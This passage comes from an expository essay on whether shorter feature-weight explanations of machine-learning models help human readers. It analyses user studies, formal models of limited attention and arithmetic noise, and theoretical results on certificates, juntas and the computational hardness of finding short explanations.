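| Interactive tool, complex model | 4.64 | 42% | 4.72 |

All four groups with interpretability tools were faster and less accurate than the control group. Kaur and colleagues conclude that the tools led people to satisfice, or settle for an answer that seemed good enough. As further evidence, they note that people with tools often chose answers that looked plausible, many of which were wrong.

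The answers are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Each question had five options, two of which counted as correct, so random picking would score 40%, about what the groups with tools scored. Three of the five options were of the plausible kind, and people with tools chose one of those 60% of the time, again matching random picking. The answers are therefore consistent with people reading quickly and stopping at something plausible, but also with people hardly reading at all. Low effort can't be the whole explanation, though, because people with interactive tools reported at least as much effort as the control group and still did badly.

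The experiment is good evidence that people don't necessarily work through an explanation they are shown. It doesn't show that the explanations were too long, because Kaur and colleagues didn't vary the number of features. The control group may also have learned more about the model simply by writing code.

How much information people use also depends on how hard it is to get. In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, Binz, Gershman and colleagues review experiments in which people choose between two options by comparing their features. Most of the evidence that people ignore features comes from studies that made features harder to access, for example by requiring participants to click on each one. In one such study, participants at first preferred to add up all the features, but slowly switched to relying on the most important one when no combination of the others could outweigh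 it.

Binz and colleagues also built a model that learns how to decide with limited computation. It learned to use only the top-ranked feature when it was given the features' ranking, and to weight all features equally when it was given only the direction of each feature's effect. When it was given neither, it learned a separate weight for each feature. In three experiments, the vast majority of people used the shortcut that the model predicted.

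If readers behave similarly, the format of an explanation could matter as much as its length. Given a ranked list, the clerk might look only at the debt ratio, which gives the right answer for the next applicant. Given plus and minus signs, the clerk might count them and get a tie of five against five.

### How many features experts use

Researchers can also infer the limit from people's decisions. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, did this with counsellors at a European public employment agency. The counsellors rated each newly registered person's risk of long-term unemployment as low, medium or high, after seeing the rating of an algorithm trained on 95 features. The researchers then fitted the same kind of statistical model to the counsellors' ratings and to the algorithm's, using a method that sets a coefficient to zero unless it helps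 predict the ratings.

The algorithm's ratings required 145 non-zero coefficients, the counsellors' pooled ratings 121, and an individual counsellor's 62. A feature can have up to three coefficients, one for each rating, so these are not counts of features. The figures may understate the difference between the algorithm and the counsellors, because the counsellors had already seen the algorithm's rating and could keep it. But the figure for individuals may be low partly because the method tends to keep fewer coefficients when it has fewer cases to learn from. The pooled figure avoids that problem, and it is only 17% below the algorithm's.

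So human judges probably use fewer features than the algorithm, but 62 coefficients require at least 21 features, which is far more than four. The number of features that influence a counsellor over many cases can be much larger than the number they consider in any one case. The Center for the Study of Intelligence quotes a similar explanation for why experts overestimate the complexity of their own judgements. The experts remember having considered each factor at some time, but don't notice that they seldom consider more than one or two at once.

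### Four formal models of a limited reader

To predict how an explanation's length affects a reader, researchers need to express the reader's limit as a formula. In the models below, the explanation lists $k$ features with weights $w_d$, the applicant's values are $x_d$, and $\hat{t}$ is the reader's estimate of the total. In all but the last model, the reader predicts approval when $\hat{t}$ is above zero.

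The simplest model is a hard cap. The reader uses a set $S$ of at most $K$ features and ignores the rest:

$$\hat{t} = \sum_{d \in S} w_d x_d, \qquad |S| \le K$$

Nofshin and colleagues simulate a user of this kind, who can use at most two features. Until the list reaches the cap, the reader uses every feature added. Beyond the cap, the effect of another feature depends on how the reader chooses. If they always choose the features with the largest weights, adding one with a small weight changes nothing. If they choose four features at random, they are certain to include both debt ratio and income when the list has four features, but the chance falls to 60% with five and 13% with ten. A long list is therefore less risky if it puts the features with the largest weights first.

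A second model has the reader work through the whole list, adding some random error with each feature:

$$\hat{t} = \sum_{d=1}^{k} (w_d x_d + \varepsilon_d), \qquad \varepsilon_d \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2)$$

Here $\varepsilon_d$ combines the errors from multiplying and adding. If the errors are independent, their total variance is $k\tau^2$, so each extra feature adds the same amount of noise, however small its weight. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.3 and the ten weights reproduce the bank's decisions. The clerk correctly predicts the next applicant's refusal 96% of the time with the short list and 75% of the time with the long one. When the applicant's income value rises to 1.3 and the bank approves, the clerk is right 47% of the time with the short list and 53% with the long one. Without arithmetic errors, the long list would give the right answer in that case, but the noise removes most of its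 advantage.

The economist Xavier Gabaix proposed a third model, the sparse max, in which attention has a price. The reader gives each feature an amount of attention $m_d$ between 0 and 1 and then acts as if its value were $m_d x_d$. For a reader who wants to estimate the total, and features that vary independently with variance $\sigma_d^2$, the best amounts of attention minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{d=1}^{k}(1-m_d)^2 w_d^2\sigma_d^2 + \kappa\sum_{d=1}^{k} m_d$$

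The first term is the loss from ignoring things and the second is the cost of attention, with price $\kappa$. The solution is

$$m_d = \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\kappa}{w_d^2\sigma_d^2}\right)$$

If every feature has a variance of 1 and $\kappa$ is 0.1, the clerk gives 0.93 of full attention to debt ratio, 0.88 to income, and none to the other eight, which effectively reduces the long list to the short one. An extra feature with a small weight has no effect, and one with a large weight helps. The list can never be too long, because in this model the reader knows which features matter before paying any attention to them, whereas a real clerk has to read a weight to find out that it is small.

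Rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced, puts the price on information instead of on features. The reader can learn anything about what is on the screen, as precisely or as vaguely as they like, and chooses the way of answering that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[u(a,s)] - \lambda\, I(X;a)$$

The first term is the reader's expected score. $I(X;a)$ is the mutual information between the displayed material $X$ and the answer $a$, a measure of how much the answer depends on what was on the screen, and $\lambda$ is the price per unit. Suppose a correct prediction scores 1, approvals and refusals are equally common, and the display contains enough to determine the output. The reader then answers correctly with probability

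$$\frac{e^{1/\lambda}}{1+e^{1/\lambda}}$$

This is 88% when $\lambda$ is 0.5, whether the total has two terms or ten. An extra feature helps if it settles cases that the display had left open, and otherwise has no effect. In this model, the reader's effort depends only on how much the answer reveals about the display, which is at most one bit for a yes/no answer, and not on the multiplications needed to reach it. Rational inattention may be quite a good model of someone glancing at a chart, but it leaves out the clerk's main difficulty, which is doing the arithmetic.

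In both sparse max and rational inattention, the reader can ignore an extra feature without loss, so neither model can explain why a longer list would make predictions worse. A hard cap can explain it if the reader chooses the wrong features, and the noise model can if the reader uses every feature. The handicappers' growing inconsistency fits either explanation. Halford's results look more like a cap, since performance dropped to chance within two steps, but they concern interactions, not sums. Slips in arithmetic are closest to the noise model, in which an extra feature is worth including only if the information it adds outweighs the error it introduces.

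## When using fewer features gives a smaller error

For a weighted sum, a short calculation with the noise model shows which features are worth using.

### The trade-off for a weighted sum

Suppose the model's total is $T = \sum_{d=1}^{D} w_d x_d$, and the features are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The reader uses a set $S$ of $k$ features and makes an independent arithmetic error $\varepsilon_d$ with variance $t$ on each one. (This $t$ is the $\tau^2$ of the noise model.) The reader's estimate $\hat{T}$ then misses the true total by

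$$\hat{T} - T = \sum_{d \in S} \varepsilon_d - \sum_{d \notin S} w_d x_d$$

All these terms are independent and average zero, so their variances add up. The variance of $w_d x_d$ is $w_d^2$, which gives an expected squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{T}-T)^2\right] = \sum_{d \notin S} w_d^2 + kt$$

Using one more feature removes its $w_d^2$ from the first part and adds $t$ to the second. So a feature is worth using only if its squared weight is greater than $t$.

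For the clerk with $\tau = 0.3$, $t$ is 0.09. The squares of the eight smaller weights add up to 0.33, so the short list gives an error of 0.33 + 0.18 = 0.51 and the long list gives 0.90. Including either of the two weights of −0.3 doesn't change the error, because its square equals $t$. The short list gives the smaller error when $t$ is above the average squared weight left out, which is about 0.041 here, so a clerk with $\tau$ below about 0.2 would do better with all ten features.

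The answer depends heavily on how the weights are distributed. Suppose a reader with $t = 0.6$ sees two made-up models with ten features each. Model A has weights of 4, 2 and 1 and seven weights of 0.5. Model B has ten weights of 1.5. Their totals have almost the same variance (22.75 for A and 22.5 for B), and this variance is also the error of a reader who uses no features and always guesses zero.

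| Features used, largest first | Error, model A | Error, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.75 | 22.50 |
| 1 | 7.35 | 20.85 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 19.20 |
| 3 | 3.55 | 17.55 |
| 4 | 3.90 | 15.90 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

For model A, three features are best, because the third has a squared weight of 1, which is above 0.6, and the fourth has only 0.25. For model B, every squared weight is 2.25, so the reader should use all ten features, and stopping at three almost triples the error. The reader's arithmetic is equally bad in both cases, so a limited reader doesn't always need a short explanation, even under a model of the reader chosen to make short explanations look useful.

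### What changes for yes/no predictions

The clerk has to predict an approval or a refusal, not the exact total, and a large error in the total often leaves the decision unchanged. If the features are normally distributed, the chance that the reader's total falls on the same side of zero as the true one is

$$1 - \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two totals. For model A, this is 87% with three features and 85% with ten. For model B, it is 66% with three and 85% with ten. So the short list cuts model A's squared error by 41% but gains only about two percentage points of correct predictions, while it costs 19 points on model B.

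The clerk's own lists are similar to model A. Averaged over all applicants, the clerk would be right about 86% of the time with two features and 83% with ten. An experiment that counted correct decisions would need many participants to detect a difference this small.

### Which mistakes favour a short list

The calculation assumes that a feature with a small weight causes as much error as one with a large weight. This is reasonable for mistakes like misremembering the running total, because a person can be off by any amount, however small the last product was. But it's wrong for some other mistakes.

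Suppose the clerk's only mistake is to get a product's sign wrong, with probability $p$. A wrong sign shifts the total by twice the product, so the expected squared error is $4pw_d^2$ from using the feature and $w_d^2$ from leaving it out. Using the feature therefore gives a smaller error whenever $p$ is below 25%, whatever the feature's weight. Even a clerk who got every fifth sign wrong would do better with the complete list, because a wrong sign on a small product changes the total only slightly.

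Even if people make more mistakes with longer lists, leaving out small weights is justified only when those mistakes are large compared with the products the weights contribute.

### Why not just ignore the small weights?

The main objection is that a complete explanation contains the sparse one. A reader of model A's ten weights can see that seven are small, skip them, and get an error of 3.55 without anyone shortening the list. The table compares ways of using an explanation, and readers don't have to use all of a longer one.

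For a short list to help, it has to give the reader something they couldn't, or in practice wouldn't, get from the long one. Saying that extra numbers are confusing only restates the claim that using fewer features can reduce error.

Selection may take effort, because the clerk has to look at a weight before skipping it. If glancing at a line takes one second and each arithmetic operation takes five, scanning ten lines takes as long as using one more feature. That hardly matters for a model with ten features, but with 95, the scan alone would take longer than a one-minute deadline allows. Sorting the list by size removes nearly all of this scanning time, because the clerk can start at the top and stop without looking at the rest.

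A reader may also choose features badly. Someone who picks three of model A's ten features at random has an expected error of 17.7, about three times the error from using everything. A real reader wouldn't pick at random, but might focus on features that matter little. The most striking value in the clerk's table is the next applicant's 2.0 for open accounts, a feature with a weight of only −0.1. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, a study of how people forecast sports games, describes forecasters who are influenced by nearly useless details and rely too little on information that does predict the result. This is only indirect evidence about explanations, since nobody gave those forecasters a list of weights.

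A reader who selects features well can even do better with the long list than with the short one. If an applicant's value for late payments is 4, that feature contributes −1.2, as much as a debt ratio of 1. The short list leaves late payments out for every applicant, but a reader with the long list can include them for this one.

Other readers may try to use every feature. They might assume that the bank wouldn't have listed a feature they could safely skip, or they might be filling in a worksheet with a row for each one. Their error on model A is then 6.0 instead of 3.55. To know how many features to use, they would have to know $t$, the size of their own mistakes. The handicappers' misplaced confidence suggests that people aren't good at judging this.

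A reader who knew $t$ wouldn't need to skip any features. They could count each product at a fraction $w_d^2/(w_d^2+t)$ of its calculated size, which is 96% for model A's largest weight and 29% for its smallest ones. If all the error comes from the individual products, this reduces the error to 2.7 with ten features and 3.2 with three, so the complete list again gives the smaller error. We would expect this from Blackwell's theorem, because even a noisy product gives some information to a reader who discounts it correctly. But the discounting takes ten more multiplications, and the errors arise because the clerk can't multiply reliably.

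### When the short list isn't part of the long one

The objection fails if someone has refitted the short explanation, that is, recalculated the remaining weights to make up for the missing features. Refitting has no effect in the models above, because independent features carry no information about one another, but it can matter a lot when features are correlated.

Suppose a model has two features with weights of 2 and 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and $t$ is again 0.6. The reader has three options:

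| Explanation | Error from the missing feature | Arithmetic error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features, weights 2 and 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| First feature only, weight 2 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 1.60 |
| First feature only, refitted weight 2.8 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.96 |

Deleting the second feature without refitting makes the prediction worse. Refitting adds 0.8 × 1 to the first weight, raising it to 2.8, so that the first feature also accounts for the part of the second that it can predict. The one-feature explanation then becomes the best of the three. A reader given the two original weights can't get 2.8 just by ignoring the second, because they would also need to know the correlation and do the calculation.

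Each sparse explanation in Nofshin and colleagues' study is likewise as faithful as its length allows. A study that compares such explanations with complete ones therefore changes both the length of the list and the weights on it. If readers do better with the sparse version, the reason may be that a computer had already adjusted the weights, not that they had fewer lines to read. A refitted weight describes what tends to happen when the first feature is high, so it would mislead a clerk who wanted to know what happens if only that feature changes.

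### Simplified examples in category learning

Psychologists have found a similar effect in people who learn from examples rather than lists of weights. Medical Xpress' *'Clean' your memory to pick a winner, study says* (2013) describes an experiment by Giguère and Love in which participants predicted the winners of Major League baseball games. After each prediction in the training phase, one group learned who had really won. The other group got fictional results in which the team with more wins overall always won. Both groups then predicted the remaining games without feedback. The second group was significantly better at predicting real games, and did about as well as a computer model optimised for prediction.

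Giguère and Love's explanation is that people making a decision retrieve only a few past cases from memory, partly by chance. If some are upsets, in which the weaker team won, a small sample can easily mislead them. Someone who could retrieve every game would see that upsets are the exception. Nicholas, Chen and Mattar (2026), in *Flexible decisions arise from resource-rational memory sampling*, found evidence that retrieval is selective. They tracked people's eyes during decisions made in front of a blank screen. People looked towards the places where they had earlier seen relevant information, and where they looked influenced their choices. A neural network trained on the task reproduced both patterns by learning to balance the expected benefit of retrieving a memory against the resources this takes.

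Giguère and Love had simplified the examples by intuition. Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, used a computer to work out which examples would be best for a given learner. Learners sorted lines into two categories by length. The categories overlapped, so even the best possible rule would be wrong 21.6% of the time.

Their model of the learner compares a new line $x$ with every remembered example $x_i$. The evidence for each category is a constant $b$ plus the similarities to that category's examples, where similarity falls with distance:

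$$E_{\text{long}} = b + \sum_{i \in \text{long}} e^{-c|x-x_i|}, \qquad P(\text{long}) = \frac{E_{\text{long}}^{\gamma}}{E_{\text{long}}^{\gamma} + E_{\text{short}}^{\gamma}}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ represents capacity. A learner with a low $\gamma$ retrieves only a few examples before answering. Patil and colleagues fitted $\gamma$ to data from Giguère and Love's participants and got about 4.8, then set it ten times higher for a high-capacity learner. If the evidence for "long" is 20% stronger than the evidence for "short", the limited learner answers "long" 71% of the time and the high-capacity learner almost always does.

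The computer then searched for the 20 training examples that would give each learner the fewest errors on 60 test lines. For the limited learner, it put the examples of each category in a clump far from the boundary. For the high-capacity learner, many sets were equally good, including one with both clumps close to the boundary and one with the examples spread out. The researchers compared these sets with random examples, which had the same overlap between categories as the test.

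| Training examples | Error, limited learner | Error, high-capacity learner |
|---|---|---|
| Clumps far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Spread out | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Clumps near the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random (average) | 33.2% | 26.2% |

Patil and colleagues then trained 600 people online, each on one of the four kinds of set, and tested them on the 60 lines without feedback. People did significantly better with the far clumps or the spread-out examples than with random ones, and significantly worse with the near clumps than with random ones. The limited model predicts this order, while the high-capacity model predicts the opposite for the near clumps. Poor eyesight can't explain these results, because 97% of participants could tell which of the two near-boundary lines was longer.

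The comparison between near and far clumps is the strongest evidence, since both sets had 20 examples with perfectly consistent labels. A learner with enough capacity would do equally well with either, but people didn't. The experiment gives less support to the more specific claim that people learn best from the set designed for a limited learner, because they did just as well with the spread-out examples, which were also optimal for the high-capacity learner.

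This is evidence that people can do better with material that leaves out difficult cases, even when a learner with more capacity would gain nothing from the change. It isn't direct evidence for shorter explanations, because all four sets were the same length. The baseball experiment also changed the results of games instead of leaving games out, which is closer to refitting a model than to deleting some of its weights. And the participants had to rely on memory, while the clerk can usually look at the weights again.

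### "Less is more" when data are scarce

The high-capacity learner in the table also did better with designed examples than with random ones, by 4.6 percentage points compared with 8.7 for the limited learner. Limited retrieval can't be the main reason for the high-capacity learner's smaller gain. Twenty random examples are a small, noisy sample, so even a learner who uses all of them can draw the wrong conclusion.

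This second cause is behind some well-known results that people might easily cite in favour of short explanations. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reviews evidence that simple rules often predict better than complicated ones. In the 1970s, Robin Dawes and others found that weighting every feature equally predicts almost as well as, and sometimes better than, multiple regression, which estimates the best weight for each feature from data. These early comparisons were slightly unfair because the researchers tested regression, but not equal weights, on new data.

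Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in 1999 with 20 datasets. Each task was to say which of two things scored higher, such as which of two Chicago high schools had more dropouts. They compared regression with two simple rules. Tallying counts the features that favour each option. Take-the-best goes through the features from the most to the least reliable and uses the first one that distinguishes the options to make its choice. Take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 features, while regression and tallying used 7.7. Regression was more accurate than both simple rules on the data used to fit it, but less accurate than both on new data.

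Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this by splitting a method's prediction error into three parts:

$$\text{total error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is the gap between the truth and what a method would conclude on average over many samples. Variance is how much its conclusions change from one sample to the next. A flexible method can have little bias but a lot of variance, because it also fits the random variation in its sample. When Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to 30 daily temperatures from London, more complicated curves always fitted those 30 days better, but a fairly simple curve best predicted the temperatures on other days.

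Regression went wrong because it had too few cases to estimate its weights accurately. Cognitive limits played no part, since a computer did all the arithmetic correctly. Gigerenzer and Brighton stress that using less information can improve accuracy even when getting more and processing it would take no effort.

The two effects are easy to confuse because the mathematics is so similar. If someone estimates the weights of independent features from $n$ cases, and the outcomes have noise with variance $\sigma^2$, each estimated weight has an error variance of roughly $\sigma^2/n$ when $n$ is large. A feature then improves predictions only if

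$$w_d^2 > \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

This is the clerk's rule with $\sigma^2/n$ in place of $t$. With a noise variance of 60 and 100 cases, the threshold is 0.6, and model A's seven small weights are again not worth including. With 1,000 cases, the threshold falls to 0.06 and all ten features are worth using. More cases wouldn't reduce a clerk's arithmetic mistakes. A calculator would, bringing $t$ close to zero, but it wouldn't help someone with too few cases.

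How much data counts as scarce depends on the problem. In a task of judging which of two cities is larger, take-the-best beat a neural network and several other methods at every sample size that Brighton tested. But in one of the artificial environments that Gigerenzer and Brighton built, take-the-best did worse than a more complex version of itself that considered how the features were related.

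A person who reads an explanation of the bank's model usually isn't short of data in this sense. The explanation gives the clerk the weights needed to predict what the model will do, so the clerk doesn't have to estimate them from past cases. The success of take-the-best is therefore little reason to cut the list to two features. Data can be scarce, however, if the explanation method estimates the weights from a small number of the model's outputs. Dropping small and unreliable weights could then help even a reasoner with no cognitive limits, but the computer could also run the model more times to get better weights.

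## Short explanations of functions that depend on many inputs

Leaving aside readers' errors, how much a short explanation can preserve depends less on the number of features in the model than on how evenly their influence is spread and whether the explanation can include different features for different cases. If a model has ten features and eight of them usually determine the output, even a reader who never makes a mistake can't predict much from the other two.

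### Weighted sums

Suppose again that the features are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each feature then adds $w_d^2$ to the variance of the total. If we sort the weights from largest to smallest, the first $k$ hold this share of the variance:

$$\text{share}_k = \frac{\sum_{d=1}^{k} w_d^2}{\sum_{d=1}^{D} w_d^2}$$

The square root of the share is the correlation between the short total and the full one. With this correlation, the earlier formula for normally distributed features and a threshold of zero shows that the two totals give the same decision with probability

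$$1 - \frac{\arccos\sqrt{\text{share}_k}}{\pi}$$

The formula follows from drawing the two totals as directions separated by an angle whose cosine is their correlation. The decisions differ only for cases in the wedges between the two boundaries, and those wedges take up a fraction of the plane equal to the angle divided by $\pi$.

Here are the results for model A, with weights of 4, 2 and 1 and seven weights of 0.5, and model B, with ten equal weights:

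| Features shown | Share, model A | Agreement, model A | Share, model B | Agreement, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 82% | 10% | 60% |
| 2 | 88% | 89% | 20% | 65% |
| 3 | 92% | 91% | 30% | 68% |
| 5 | 95% | 92% | 50% | 75% |
| 9 | 99% | 97% | 90% | 90% |

Guessing would give 50%. Two features are enough for 89% agreement with model A, but model B needs nine to do as well.

An explanation must always capture about 90.5% of the variance to agree with the model 90% of the time. If the model has 100 equally weighted features, the explanation needs 91 of them. An explanation with only two features agrees with that model 55% of the time.

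The zero threshold matters because it makes approvals and refusals equally common. If a bank approves only one applicant in ten, someone who always predicts a refusal is right 90% of the time without any explanation. A short explanation of that bank's model could match 90% of its decisions and still not help people predict them any better.

### Choosing the features case by case

The calculation above uses the same features for every applicant. An explanation of a single decision can be much shorter because it can name only the features that determined that decision.

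Suppose a bank approves only applicants who meet all nine of its yes/no conditions, which makes the decision an AND function. If an applicant fails one condition, that alone is enough for a refusal. If an applicant is approved, all nine conditions matter, because failing any of them would have changed the decision.

A majority vote of nine inputs always needs five matching votes to settle. Parity, which is true when an odd number of inputs are true, needs all nine because changing any one input reverses the output. Even someone who knows eight inputs can only guess the result.

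A short explanation may still be useful if it makes the output likely but not certain. If every vote is an independent coin toss, one vote matches the result of a nine-way majority about 64% of the time. It decides the result when the other eight votes split evenly, which happens 27% of the time, and otherwise it matches half the time. The table below makes the same assumption about every input. In the first majority column, the explanation always shows the same inputs, and the reader goes with the majority of them, guessing if there is a tie. In the second, it shows inputs that match the outcome of the case it explains, and the figure is the share of all cases with those input values that have the same outcome.

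| Inputs shown | Majority, same inputs every time | Majority, inputs that match the outcome | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 64% | 50% |
| 3 | 71% | 89% | 50% |
| 5 | 79% | 100% | 50% |

Choosing the inputs case by case raises the figure for three inputs from 71% to 89%, but each explanation then applies to fewer cases. An explanation that lists three "yes" votes applies only to the one case in eight with the same three votes. One that lists five votes applies to one case in 32, while one that names a failed condition in the AND applies to half of all cases. A shorter list is therefore more likely to be relevant to the clerk's next applicant, even if the clerk has no cognitive limits.

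### Certificates that allow some error

Computer scientists call a set of features that settles an output a certificate. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, define a version that allows some error. A set $C$ of at most $k$ features is a size-$k$, $\varepsilon$-error certificate for the input $x$ if

$$\Pr_{y}\left[f(y) \neq f(x) \mid y_C = x_C\right] \le \varepsilon$$

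Here $y$ is a random input with the same values as $x$ on the features in $C$. Three matching votes in the nine-way majority are a certificate with an error of 11%.

A certificate, meaning a set of inputs that guarantees the model's output, can be much shorter if it is allowed a tiny error. Suppose a model asks 101 yes/no questions. A yes to the first is worth 100 points, a yes to any other is worth one point, and the model approves at 120 points. For an applicant who answered yes to everything, a certificate that guarantees the approval needs the first question and 20 others. But if the other answers are coin tosses, the first question alone has an error of less than one in a billion, because 100 tosses almost never give fewer than 20 yeses. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) states that, even for a weighted sum, a certificate that is right 99.9999% of the time can be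 arbitrarily smaller than the smallest one that is always right.

The main theorem of Blanc and colleagues gives an algorithm that finds certificates for any model a computer can query. Let $\mathcal{C}(f)$ be the size of the smallest zero-error certificate, averaged over all inputs. For at least a share $1-\delta$ of inputs, the algorithm finds an $\varepsilon$-error certificate whose size is at most a polynomial in $\mathcal{C}(f)$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. This bound doesn't depend on the total number of features, so adding thousands of irrelevant features to a model needn't make its explanations longer.

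The theorem assumes yes/no features and uniformly random inputs, so the features are independent. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) also notes that the algorithm can fail on some inputs and that its certificates can be wrong. The bound is also far too large to guarantee anything a person could read. Working through the proof shows that it grows with the sixth power of $\mathcal{C}(f)$ and the thirtieth power of $1/\varepsilon$.

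The average certificate size is still useful because it shows whether a function that depends on many inputs can usually be explained with only a few of them. The average is 9 for parity with nine inputs and 5 for a nine-way majority. For an AND of nine conditions, it is only about 1.02, because 511 of the 512 possible combinations of input values contain at least one failed condition, and one failed condition is enough to explain the output.

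### Whether a computer can find the short list

A method may produce a long explanation even when a short one exists. Blanc and colleagues give an example in which the output is the parity of two unknown features among $d$, so every output has a certificate of size two. A popular heuristic by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin builds certificates by repeatedly adding the feature that most improves precision. But neither relevant feature improves precision alone, so the heuristic can't distinguish them from the others and may add all $d-2$ irrelevant features.

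The algorithm of Blanc and colleagues instead adds the feature that, when fixed, most reduces how often random changes in the inputs change the output. Suppose each input has a 10% chance of being redrawn at random, and so a 5% chance of changing. If the output is the parity of two features, it changes 9.5% of the time. Fixing one of those features lowers this to 5%, while fixing any other feature makes no difference. The algorithm can therefore identify one relevant feature before it has found the other.

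Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can decide in every case whether an explanation of a given size exists. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) study sets of features that keep the output the same with probability at least $\delta$ when the remaining features are random. (Their $\delta$ is $1-\varepsilon$ in the notation of certificates.) They prove that deciding whether such a set of size $k$ exists is NP^PP-complete for any $\delta$ from 1/2 up to but not including 1.

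Checking a given set is hard because it requires counting how many of the possible completions keep the output the same, though a computer can usually estimate this well by sampling. Searching through all the possible sets is also hard, and sampling doesn't remove that difficulty. Wäldchen and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest set, for any $\alpha$ above zero. Listing all $d$ features is never off by more than a factor of $d$, so efficient algorithms can't guarantee much better than that.

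These are worst-case results for Boolean functions with independent, uniformly random inputs, and they matter only when there are many features. With ten yes/no features, a computer can try all 1,024 possible sets of features, but with 95 there are about $4 \times 10^{28}$ sets, which is too many to try.

Short explanations are much easier to find for some types of model. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) look for sets of features that make the model's output sufficiently probable. They settle for a locally minimal set, where removing any one feature would push the probability below the target. They prove that finding one takes polynomial time for decision trees. For naive Bayes classifiers, which add up one term per feature much as the clerk does, it takes pseudo-polynomial time, which also depends on the size of the numbers involved.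 In their experiments, these sets usually contained no smaller set that met the target.

A set of inputs that explains a decision can be minimal, meaning that none of them can be left out, without being the smallest such set. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor, and also anyone who meets nine other conditions. If an applicant has a guarantor and meets all nine conditions, the guarantor alone explains the approval. The nine conditions together also explain it, and none of them can be left out, so a method that looks for a minimal set could return a list nine times longer than necessary.

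Izza and colleagues also criticise common explanation methods because the explanations they produce can fit both an approved application and a refused one. Probabilistic explanations can do this too, since they are allowed to be wrong for some applicants. Their advantage is that the method limits how often this happens.

### One short list for everyone

Short explanations chosen case by case can name different features for each applicant. Using the same few features for everyone works only if the whole function is close to a junta, a function that depends on only a few of its inputs.

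Ehud Friedgut proved in 1998 that some functions must be. The influence of an input is the probability that changing it changes the output, and the total influence, $\text{Inf}(f)$, is the sum over all inputs. Diakonikolas and Servedio (2009), in *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions*, state the theorem as follows: for uniformly random inputs, every Boolean function agrees with some junta on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, and the junta uses at most

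$$2^{O(\text{Inf}(f)/\varepsilon)}$$

inputs. As in the theorem about certificates, the total number of inputs doesn't appear in the bound. The $O$ hides a constant factor in the exponent.

| Function of nine inputs | Influence of each input | Total influence | Average certificate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.004 | 0.04 | 1.02 |
| Majority | 0.27 | 2.46 | 5 |
| Parity | 1 | 9 | 9 |

Friedgut's theorem is of little use for functions this small. If the hidden constant were one, the bound for the nine-way majority with an error of 10% would be about 25 million inputs. The theorem is useful only when the total influence is much smaller than the logarithm of the number of inputs.

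Diakonikolas and Servedio prove a much stronger bound for threshold functions, which are weighted sums with a cut-off, like the bank's model. Approximating one takes only $\text{Inf}(f)^2$ inputs times a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. But for a majority vote of $n$ inputs, the total influence grows like $\sqrt{n}$, so the bound grows like $n$ and doesn't shorten the explanation. A better theorem couldn't help, because any function that agrees with a majority vote 90% of the time must use at least a constant fraction of the inputs. This fits the earlier calculation, in which 100 equal weights required a list of 91, but is stronger because it covers every way of using the inputs, not just adding them up.

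Low total influence doesn't guarantee a short list either. The Tribes function divides its inputs into groups and outputs true if every input in at least one group is true. *Influence as soft sparsity* (2026) uses this function to confirm that the exponential in Friedgut's theorem is unavoidable. With $d$ inputs, Tribes has a total influence of only about $\log d$, but any good approximation needs at least on the order of $d/\log d$ inputs.

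A small example shows why case-by-case explanations do so much better here. Suppose a lender sorts 15 conditions into five groups of three and approves anyone who meets all three conditions in at least one group. If applicants have a 50% chance of meeting each condition, independently of the others, the lender approves 49% of them. Three conditions from one group are enough to explain any approval, and five failed conditions, one from each group, are enough to explain any refusal. But an explanation that always showed the same group of three would let a reader predict only 64% of decisions correctly.

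A short explanation of a function like this one can be faithful if it changes from applicant to applicant, but it can't also be perfectly robust.

### Correlated features

So far the features have been independent, which is rarely true of real applicants. Someone with a high income is more likely to have savings and to pay on time. Correlation can make a short explanation work much better, as it did in the earlier refitting example.

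Take model B, with its ten weights of 1.5, and suppose every pair of features has a correlation of 0.8. Two features now account for 91% of the variance in the total instead of 20%, and agreement rises from 65% to 90%. To estimate the total well, the explanation has to be refitted, which raises the two weights from 1.5 to about 6.8 and cuts the expected squared error from 119 to 16. (Refitting doesn't change the yes/no predictions here, because it multiplies both weights by the same number.)

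Suppose an applicant has just moved from abroad, with a value of 1 for income and savings but −1 for the other eight features, such as the age of their oldest account. The refitted explanation gives a total of about 13.7, which looks like a safe approval, but the model's total is −9, which means a refusal. Readers can't tell this from the explanation because it omits the features that make the applicant unusual. With all ten weights, they would get the right answer.

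If past applicants followed the assumed correlations, this mistake would almost never show up in a test. Among applicants with a value of 1 on both listed features, the model would refuse only about one in 2,700. But if the bank began lending to many recent immigrants, the old correlations might no longer hold. If the features became independent, agreement between the explanation and the model would fall back to 65%, even though neither had changed.

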